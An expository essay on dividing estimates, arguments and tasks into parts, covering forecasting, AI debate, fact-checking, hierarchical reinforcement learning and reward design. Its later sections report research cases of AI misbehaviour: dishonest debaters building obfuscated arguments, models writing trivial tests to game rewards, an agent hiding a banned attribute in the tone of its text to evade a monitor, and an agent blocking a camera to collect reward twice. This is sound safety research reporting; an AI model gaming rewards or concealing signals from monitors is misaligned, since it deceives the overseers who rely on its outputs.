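Dividing the estimate helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones, although several of these differences could be due to chance. People have little feel for numbers in the millions, and the parts may be more familiar. In the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the answer, so the division replaced one hard question with several. Their estimates of the United States population, a figure listed in almanacs, were typically wrong by a factor of about two in that question.

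The size of the answer is only a rough guide to whether splitting an estimate into parts will help. MacGregor and Armstrong counted numbers with seven or more digits as large, though they had used a stricter limit when reanalysing earlier studies. The number of digits also depends on the unit, so the same distance can have more digits in inches than in miles. MacGregor and Armstrong also recommend checking whether people agree more about the parts than about the whole. People's confidence in their estimates is a poor substitute for this check. People who estimated from parts expected 33 per cent of their answers to be within 10 per cent of the truth, but only 9 per cent were. For direct estimates, the figures were 39 and 11 per cent.

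The effect of errors in the parts also depends on whether the solver adds the parts or multiplies them. Suppose the couple's budget for Lisbon has 16 items of €100 each, and they typically misjudge an item by €20. If the errors are independent, overestimates partly offset underestimates, so the typical error in the total is √16 × €20 = €80, or 5 per cent of €1,600. If the couple are wrong about prices in Lisbon generally, all 16 errors go in the same direction and add up to €320, or 20 per cent.

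Most budgets lie somewhere between these cases. If σ is the typical error of an item, *n* the number of items and ρ the correlation between any two errors, the typical error in the total is

σ√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.25, this gives €174, more than twice the error for independent items. Even if the couple divided their spending into hundreds of such items, the error would never fall below 10 per cent of the total, because more detail doesn't remove a mistake that affects every item.

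Even independent errors usually accumulate when estimates are multiplied. If four estimates are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4 when the errors are independent and 2.1 when they all go in the same direction. Multiplying therefore helps only when the solver can estimate the parts much more accurately than the whole.

### Chains of premises

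An argument that needs six premises, each with an 80 per cent probability given the ones before it, has a probability of 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or 26 per cent. The calculation follows from the rule

*P*(*A* and *B* and *C*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) × *P*(*C* | *A* and *B*)

where *P*(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* if *A* is true. The rule is always correct, but people may put the wrong numbers into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, uses the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for making almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages and multiplying.

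His example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast, which divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. As *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) explains, Silver gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at each stage and therefore about 2 per cent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent. The initial 2 per cent forecast might still have been reasonable. The likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the other two.

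A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Before the first stage, the candidate has a 50 per cent chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying that figure across six stages gives 1.6 per cent. But a strong candidate passes all six 53 per cent of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the correct chance of passing all six is about 27 per cent. Someone who has seen the candidate pass four stages can be almost certain that the candidate is strong.

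An estimate of the danger from advanced AI has drawn similar criticism. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives will seek power over people. It divides the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, which are roughly that such systems become feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, making them safe is difficult, some do enormous damage, humanity loses control as a result, and this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the premises and got about 5 per cent.

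Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought this figure was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near 50 per cent. Their combined probability for *n* premises will then be about 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> whatever the subject, which is 1.6 per cent for six premises and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, and Soares pointed out that Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between these two figures.

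Soares then tried both versions himself. With three premises, he assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. With six, he assigned 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, which multiply to 69 per cent. The longer list lowered his answer by eight points, but he had expected this, so the test is weak.

Negating Carlsmith's premises doesn't solve the problem. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of them is false, so if each has an even chance of being false, the probability of escape is 63 in 64. Soares suggested comparing Carlsmith's argument with one in which *survival* requires several conditions, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent, safety-conscious research culture. Someone could give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent and conclude that the chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent.

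Carlsmith replied that some conclusions do depend on many separate conditions. Several unrelated things have to happen for someone to be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. When the stages share a common cause, he would make that cause a premise, which in Silver's forecast could be that Trump is an effective campaigner. He also considered three premises close to the minimum for his subject, because reasonable people can have largely unrelated doubts about when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it is to make safe and whether humanity will fail. Soares's alternative also needs a probability that all three of its conditions are necessary, because humanity might survive without meeting them all.

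Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism. He was thinking of changing one premise because, in a world where AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may also take over completely. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The number of premises probably explains only a small part of the original disagreement. Carlsmith's two versions both gave about 5 per cent, whereas assigning 50 per cent to every premise would have made one answer eight times as high as the other. He may have adjusted his figures to make the versions agree, but Soares still reached 69 per cent with his own list of six premises. They also disagreed about AI itself. Carlsmith expected researchers to gain years of useful experience with increasingly capable systems, while Soares doubted they would solve the technical problem in time.

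In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advised against this style of reasoning altogether, but there is little direct evidence on whether that advice improves forecasts. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which found benefits when forecasters estimated trends and seasonal changes separately. The review also warned that dividing a judgement can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire the forecaster. Forecasting sales from trends is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of yes-or-no events. The post that quotes the review suggests an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts, some with explicit stages and some without, which should take less than six hours.

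People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply when they should. If a plan requires opening ten independent locks and each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, the plan works only 35 per cent of the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a list of alternative routes can also exaggerate a probability. If someone lists ten independent ways for a project to fail and gives each a 7 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure is 52 per cent. Support theory adds that naming the routes may itself make them seem more likely.

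### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Checking a sample of an argument's steps may not help if the argument is long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and the conclusion depends on all of them. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2 per cent chance of finding the mistake, and would have to check 500 for an even chance.

*Debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, is meant to avoid this search. Two models defend different answers to a question that is too hard for the human judge. They divide their arguments into smaller claims and keep dividing a disputed claim until they reach one the judge can decide. The judge doesn't have to examine every step, because the honest debater should know which one to attack.

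In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with debate, which their team had tested on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. They call this the *obfuscated argument* problem.

RSA-2048, a very large number that is extremely difficult to factor, illustrates the problem. An honest debater can use a mathematical test to show that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there is no such factor below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would need to know something about the factors to say which. This example probably wouldn't fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a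 number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. For the physics questions, however, the researchers found no obvious way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. The debater chooses a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then chooses more claims in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,024, so the debater almost certainly has a false claim to build on.

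A judge can't identify a dishonest argument by its length alone. An honest expert may believe something because of years of experience, but have to convince the judge with a long series of simple steps that doesn't resemble the expert's own reasoning. The steps the judge checks are all correct in an honest argument and almost all correct in an obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust a divided argument only if it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. For example, if a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, a judge who checks 20 random steps of a failed argument will find a mistake about 88 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano doubted that such arguments, whether short or robust, can justify many important decisions, and thought the problem might also limit iterated amplification.

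*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes giving the two debaters different jobs. The *prover* divides the question into sub-questions and claims an answer to each. The *estimator* only gives the probability that each answer is right and doesn't have to identify a wrong one. The prover can then dispute one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that sub-question.

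In the RSA example, the estimator could give each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't reliably show that one of these probabilities is too low. The dishonest argument fails because two claims with even odds don't establish the conclusion. If the prover hides another flaw at the next level, the estimator's probability will be wrong by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of sub-questions, or one percentage point when there are ten.

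The proposal assumes that the two debaters have comparable computing power, since a much stronger prover might recognise false claims that the estimator cannot. It also assumes *stability*, meaning that small errors in the estimator's probabilities don't change the answer to the main question. A correct argument with 1,000 essential steps would not be stable. If the estimator gave each step a probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 100, and these were multiplied, the conclusion's probability would fall to 37 per cent. An honest prover would need to find an argument less sensitive to small errors, and we cannot learn from a theorem how often one exists for questions people care about.

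### Fact-checking one claim at a time

Fact-checking systems often split a text into short claims and compare each with a source. Suppose a language model writes in a travel guide that a hotel opened in 2019, has 80 rooms and keeps its reception open all night. The hotel's website confirms the first two details but lists reception as closing at eleven. A system that judges the sentence as a whole may accept it because most of it is correct. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes this kind of error and proposes checking each detail separately.

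The system then needs a rule for combining the results. *CREDENCE* describes its rule inconsistently, once as a majority vote and once as rejecting any sentence with a refuted part. In the hotel example, a majority vote would accept the false sentence by two parts to one, so splitting it would not have helped.

A stricter rule accepts a sentence only if the source supports every part. This catches more false sentences but rejects more true ones. If a checker correctly recognises 95 per cent of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept only 81 per cent of true sentences with four parts. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports slightly lower accuracy with this rule and attributes the drop to minor details that are hard to verify. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting sentences into two to four facts multiplied the cost by two to four, but made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy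 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers. *MiniCheck* recommends not splitting claims until doing so clearly improves accuracy.

Splitting a claim seems more useful when it helps the system find better evidence. A search for the hotel's reception hours is more likely to find the right page than a search for the whole sentence about the hotel, which may return general descriptions. *QuanTemp* (2024), which collects real claims involving numbers, reports that splitting helped most with partly correct claims and attributes this to better evidence.

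*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested the role of evidence more directly and measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. F1 rose by 0.06 when each sub-claim came with its own matching evidence, but hardly changed when every sub-claim came with the evidence for the original claim. On another set of claims, adding unreliable sub-claims without evidence or verdicts lowered F1 by 0.07.

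The splitting step can also introduce errors. A model asked to list the claims in a text may add one that isn't there, which the system will then wrongly attribute to the writer. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends removing every sub-claim that the original text doesn't support. With one method, this removed an average of 1.2 out of 43.5 sub-claims.

The same study found that FActScore, the share of a text's claims that are supported, depends on how the system divides the text. A biography with eight true statements and two false ones scores 80 per cent. If the system splits each true statement into two true parts but leaves the false ones whole, the score rises to 89 per cent without any change to the biography.

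## How training on sub-tasks changes what a model learns

A score that depends on how someone splits a text becomes a bigger problem when developers train a model to raise it. The model adapts to whichever parts earn a reward and carries what it has learned into other tasks. The problem is older than language models, and it is easiest to see in a robot that has to choose between two doors.

### Two doors

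A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a programmer divides a task into sub-tasks and an agent learns a policy for each. Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives the example of a robot that starts in one room and has to reach a goal in the next. One sub-task is to leave the room, and the other is to go from the door to the goal. Suppose the distances are as follows:

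| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Far | 5 | 3 | 8 |

If the robot loses one point for each step, it learns to leave by the near door, because that completes the first sub-task in the fewest steps. It then takes the shortest route from there to the goal. Each policy is optimal for its own sub-task, but the robot takes 12 steps when it could have taken eight.

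Dietterich calls a policy *recursively optimal* if the agent does each sub-task as well as possible, given how it does the smaller sub-tasks within that sub-task. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if no other policy that fits the division earns more reward overall. The route through the far door also fits the division, since the robot still leaves the room and then goes to the goal. The robot misses this better route because it optimizes each sub-task separately. In the block-search model, by contrast, the division itself could rule out the better solution.

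Dietterich's method, MAXQ, splits the value of a choice into two terms:

*Q*(*i*, *s*, *a*) = *V*(*a*, *s*) + *C*(*i*, *s*, *a*)

*Q* is the total reward an agent can expect in task *i* if it carries out sub-task *a* from state *s* and then finishes the task. *V* is the reward it earns during the sub-task, and *C* is the reward it earns afterwards. The near door's value is −3 − 9 = −12, and the far door's is −5 − 3 = −8. But while the robot learns to leave the room, it compares only −3 with −5.

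The programmer can correct this with a penalty for ending the sub-task at each door. Penalties of 9 points for the near door and 3 for the far door would make the robot choose the far door. They don't have to be exact, because from this starting point the near door's penalty only has to be more than two points higher. But the programmer has to know something about the next room to set them. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and improves them automatically, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than solving it undivided.

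An agent that ignores its destination can use one policy for leaving a room. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes the alternative, in which the designer includes the destination in the sub-task and the agent picks the exit that makes the total journey shortest. With 20 destinations, the agent might then have to learn 20 policies for leaving the same room. In Dietterich's experiments, when sub-tasks could ignore irrelevant information, MAXQ learned much faster than a method that didn't divide the task, so it may be worth accepting a slightly worse policy in exchange for faster learning.

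The conflict arises only when a sub-task can end in more than one way, such as leaving a room that has several doors. A language model can complete almost any written sub-task in many ways, and some of them will be more useful than others for what comes next.

The programmer can also define success badly. If leaving the second room counts as completing the second sub-task, the robot may walk in and out forever, completing a sub-task each time.

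### Training a model to give the combined answer

Developers may have to train on parts because nobody can judge the whole. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification* for such tasks. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system:

1. A person receives the question and writes a sub-question, such as which design would cost less.
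2. A copy of the model answers it. The person reads the answer and can ask further sub-questions, which other copies answer.
3. The person combines the answers into a judgement about the designs.
4. The developers train the model to give this judgement directly when it sees the original question.
5. The person uses the improved model to help with harder questions, and the process repeats.

The model's answers are random at first, so the person can answer only simple questions that don't need its help. Once the model has learned to answer these, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. If every question has three sub-questions, ten rounds of division correspond to a tree with 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 questions at the bottom. Nobody has to work through the whole tree, because in each round the person divides a question only once and the model answers the sub-questions using what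 it has already learned.

The 2018 experiments used five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a table showing where each of 64 items moves, and had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 moves. A question about 12 moves, for example, can be answered by finding where the item is after six moves, then where six more would take it. A program, rather than a person, wrote the sub-questions, and a second model learned to imitate the program.

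The main model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 questions to the dividing program, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This supports the idea that examples of how to divide a task can be much easier to provide than examples of its solution. But these tasks had known, exact divisions. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can divide interesting real tasks, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments don't show whether this is true.

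The trained model may learn to treat the problem as a whole instead of keeping it divided. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving the parts independently can be much less efficient. The model could then also avoid the handoffs in which separate solvers lose information.

However, the person's questions still influence what the model learns to value. Iterated amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, so the model learns what is good from how the person divides questions and combines answers. If nobody asks how much noise the trams would make at night, the training answers will leave out noise, and the model may learn to ignore it even when it is given the complete design. People tend to overlook missing branches, so this is a realistic concern, although these experiments did not test it.

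Later proposals kept the basic procedure and added safeguards. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one in which a person inspects the model during training, with the model's help.

### Summaries built from passages

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied a simpler version to a task that people care about. The OpenAI team used GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary remained. For context, the program also showed the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

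People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers used these judgements for reinforcement learning. Training on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example, because someone would have had to read each book. But the people giving feedback judged a summary only against the text the model had received for that step. The reward for a passage summary did not depend on how useful it was at the next level, so the model, like the robot, learned to do each part well without learning what would be useful for the next one.

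Wu and colleagues tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book and rated summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for over 15 per cent, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, however, its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

The book summaries often read like lists of events. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir, by a version of the model trained only to imitate examples, suddenly introduces a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining why she matters. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a woman's hand for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal.

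Other failures are harder to fix by making individual summaries more accurate. A summariser working on an early chapter of a mystery cannot know that a minor detail will later identify the murderer. A novelist may show growing resentment through small remarks in many chapters. Each remark can be too minor for a chapter summary, although together they make up one of the book's main themes. A detail with an even chance of surviving each of four rounds of summarising will reach the final summary only one time in 16.

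More training at the upper levels did not solve these problems. A model trained on one group of 10 to 13 passages and their combined summary did about as well on whole books as one trained at all levels. The final version of the largest model trained at all levels was noticeably worse than an earlier version. Wu and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated from each level to the next, and that the model repeatedly had to work with summaries unlike those in its training data.

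Newer models still have this problem. *FABLES* (2024) examined summaries of 26 books, again built by merging summaries of parts. People checked 3,158 claims against the books and found that all the models tested frequently left out key events, details and themes. These results don't show how much merging contributed to the omissions, since a model that reads the whole book may also misjudge what is important.

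Researchers have since tried giving models more context. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) compares methods that include updating one summary while moving through a book and, for models with enough context, summarising the whole book at once. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) still merges summaries but adds passages from the original text, and concludes that covering more of the source makes the final summary more faithful. With these passages, the model may recover information that a lower-level summary left out, provided the system retrieves the right ones.

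### Rewarding steps or results

The book project rewarded the model for intermediate results. Developers who train models to reason have to decide whether to do the same. Ought distinguishes *process-based* systems, in which people supervise understandable steps, from *outcome-based* systems, which developers optimise as a whole for the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two rewards for a problem *x*, reasoning steps *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z<sub>T</sub>* and answer *y* as

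*R*<sub>out</sub>(*x*, *y*) = 1 if a checker accepts *y*, and 0 otherwise

*R*<sub>proc</sub>(*x*, *z*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *r<sub>t</sub>*(*x*, *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z<sub>t</sub>*)

An outcome reward is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but it provides little information. If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has only a 6 per cent chance of containing a success. Even a success doesn't show which steps were useful. Suppose a model has to calculate the price of four nights at €90 each with a €20 discount. If it multiplies wrongly and gets €380, then mistakenly subtracts €40, it reaches the correct answer of €340 and receives full reward despite both errors.

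Rewarding each step would penalise both errors. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a 2023 study found that rewarding each step improved results on difficult mathematics problems and helped models avoid reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning. Choosing the most informative problems for people to check also made their feedback 2.6 times as efficient.

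Rewarding individual steps is difficult because each step has to be scored. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the scores usually come from another trained model, which may be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit. An outcome reward is harder to exploit if the checker is reliable. Step rewards can also lead to unnecessarily long reasoning, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026).

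The rule for combining the scores can cause this by itself. Suppose one solution has four correct steps and reaches the right answer. Another has 20 correct but trivial steps, then a wrong one that ruins the answer. With one point for each correct step, the rewards are:

| Reward | Four useful steps, right answer | Twenty trivial steps and a mistake, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 4 | 20 |
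| Average step score | 1 | 0.95 |
| Lowest step score | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome only | 1 | 0 |

Adding the scores rewards padding, and averaging them barely penalises the decisive mistake. Using the lowest score separates the solutions, but it would also reject a solution in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and corrects it.

Step rewards can also fail to help. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many designs it tested worked, across models of three sizes and two sets of problems. The designs divided the reasoning by sentences, lines or special markers, and scored it with a language model, fixed rules or measures of uncertainty. A reward that was plausible for one kind of problem, such as linear algebra, did not suit another, such as logical inference.

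The positive results from mathematics therefore don't show that step rewards are better in general. Step rewards seem most promising when people agree on what a good step looks like. *VeriGate* tries to add step feedback while keeping the reliability of checking the final answer, which is sensible when such a check exists. On tasks without a reliable check, there is also a risk that the model may learn to influence the judge.

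### Optimising one step at a time

A model can sometimes get a high reward through a series of steps that each look harmless. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and it is multi-step if at least two steps are necessary for that reward.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program. It can get up to one point for correct tests and up to one more for code that passes them. Thorough tests might score 1 and lead to code that scores 0.6, for a total of 1.6. Trivial tests might score 1 and lead to code that also scores 1, for a total of 2, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests.

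MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this incentive. When choosing an action at step *i*, an ordinary agent tries to maximise the current reward plus all later ones (leaving aside any discount for delay):

*r<sub>i</sub>* + *r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + … + *r<sub>T</sub>*

A MONA agent maximises only the current reward and a judge's approval:

*r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*I*</sup> + *r<sub>i</sub>*<sup>*A*</sup>

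The approval term is the judge's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens. In the example with two doors, a judge who knows the building would give the far door more approval. The agent could then learn the shorter route even though it considers only one step at a time. In the coding example, the agent gains nothing at the first step from making the second step easier.

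Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three environments. In one, the coding task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write ten tests. The reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests and scored well in training, but its programs did badly on separate high-quality tests. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. Both versions received the same feedback at each step.

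In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always matched the rewarded decision, while cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to leave nationality out but describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on where the applicant came from. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the agent's results became much worse, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

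In the third environment, an agent pushes blocks on a small grid. It should push one block into a hole, after which a camera detects the block and ends the task. If the agent pushes a block in front of the camera, it can put two blocks in the hole and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these results from the data that the original researchers released, together with the best result from a small experiment of his own:

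| Training | Blocked the camera and exploited the reward | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, but in practice a person or model would have to estimate it. When Heath used approval from a trained model, the agent did not exploit the reward, but it usually failed at the task. This may be because he trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The experiment also doesn't show that approval from a trained model can prevent exploitation, because a more capable agent might find ways to exploit that model.

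The judge also has to predict consequences instead of observing them. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, because the copy responded to that tone. A better predictor could have a similar effect. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and so encourage the agent to keep using the signal.

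MONA doesn't prevent exploitation within a single step. The coding agent could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. Steps therefore have to be small enough for someone to evaluate accurately.

The same restriction can rule out good strategies. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that experts took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. A human judge would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. An ordinary agent can learn odd-looking actions that earn reward much later, whether they are clever strategies or harmful tricks. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for safety. They do not recommend MONA for the kind of systems available in early 2025, and intended it for future agents whose plans people can't reliably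 evaluate. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm an undetected trick could do and how often the best strategy is one that no judge would recognise.

### Training the decomposer

So far, the training has mostly improved the solver, but developers can also train the model that writes the sub-tasks. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system in which one model divides a task and others carry out the parts. The system stores specialised agents that have worked well and can reuse them. The researchers trained a Qwen3-30B model on divisions that had led to success, and had it direct the same solver, DeepSeek-V3.2, before and after this training.

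The evidence that training the decomposer helped is weak. On 50 difficult software problems, the system solved 17 with the untrained decomposer and 20 with the trained one. It solved five problems only with the trained decomposer and two only with the untrained one. If training made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the trained decomposer would occur about 23 per cent of the time. On 100 questions that required searching the web, both versions answered 32 per cent correctly.

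In individual cases, the untrained decomposer sometimes left out a sub-task for checking the work or combined unrelated concerns in one broad sub-task. Training reduced these mistakes, but it sometimes made sub-tasks so narrow that the solver missed unusual cases it would have noticed with broader instructions. A more precise sub-task can make the work easier, but it can also make the solver less likely to consider things the decomposer didn't foresee.

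Wu, Hu and colleagues also varied which model wrote the sub-tasks and which solved them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, the system solved 50 per cent of the software problems. It solved 34 per cent when the untrained Qwen model wrote the sub-tasks and DeepSeek solved them, and 4 per cent when Qwen did both. A single DeepSeek agent that didn't divide the work also solved 34 per cent, so using the weaker model to write the sub-tasks removed the benefit of division. Using it to solve them as well caused a much larger drop.

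A separate experiment used Qwen3.5-35B, without further training, for both jobs on 50 other software problems. The complete system solved 30, compared with 26 without dividing the problems and 24 without its library of earlier agents. Each result is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the drop of four problems without division could easily be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning could instead teach a model when to delegate to several solvers in parallel, but the reward is hard to choose. Suppose a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time when it works alone and only 20 per cent when it delegates, because it still writes poor instructions. If the reward depends only on the final result, training will discourage delegation, even if good instructions would eventually raise the success rate to 60 per cent.

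A 0.15-point bonus would raise the average reward for delegating to 0.35 points, compared with 0.30 for working alone. But the model could get 0.45 by doing the work alone and starting a few useless sub-agents to collect the bonus. Rewarding completed sub-tasks would encourage it to create easy ones, whether or not they help. One option is to give a bonus early in training and gradually remove it, so that the model can practise delegating but is eventually rewarded only when delegating improves its results.

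### Rewards made of listed criteria

When no program can check the result, a developer can reward a model for meeting a list of criteria. The list divides a good answer into parts, much as sub-tasks divide the work. Suppose a model writes travel plans of up to 300 words and earns points for including a flight, a hotel, restaurants and the total price. Before training, it uses 40 words to warn that the hotel's reception closes at eleven. The warning earns no points and takes up space that could go to another restaurant, so the model will probably learn to leave it out.

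Without a word limit, the model might keep the warning because it wouldn't use up words needed to meet the listed criteria. The model might even learn to give such warnings more often if one criterion were that the traveller can get into the hotel on the first night. How training changes an unlisted quality therefore depends on how that quality affects the listed ones.

The coding experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports this. Neither training method's criteria included how much of the problem the tests covered, but only ordinary reinforcement learning created an incentive to neglect this coverage. The experiment used only one artificial environment, but it shows that the same omission can lead to different behaviour.

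Overall ratings can cover qualities that nobody listed. In the book project, Wu and colleagues relied mainly on people's ratings of a summary's overall quality, and asked about accuracy, coverage, coherence and abstraction separately. Raters also had to consider the summary's length, partly so that the model couldn't improve its score just by writing more. But even when rating overall quality, a person who sees only one passage can't give credit for preserving a theme that becomes clear 20 chapters later.

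Adding a criterion may also change only what is easy to observe. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent avoided mentioning nationality, as required, but still used it to make decisions. The monitor apparently had little to do with this, because when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the agent still avoided mentioning it and hid it in the tone. A developer could test for this by changing the nationality in an application and checking whether the decision changes, but would first have to suspect that the model was using it.
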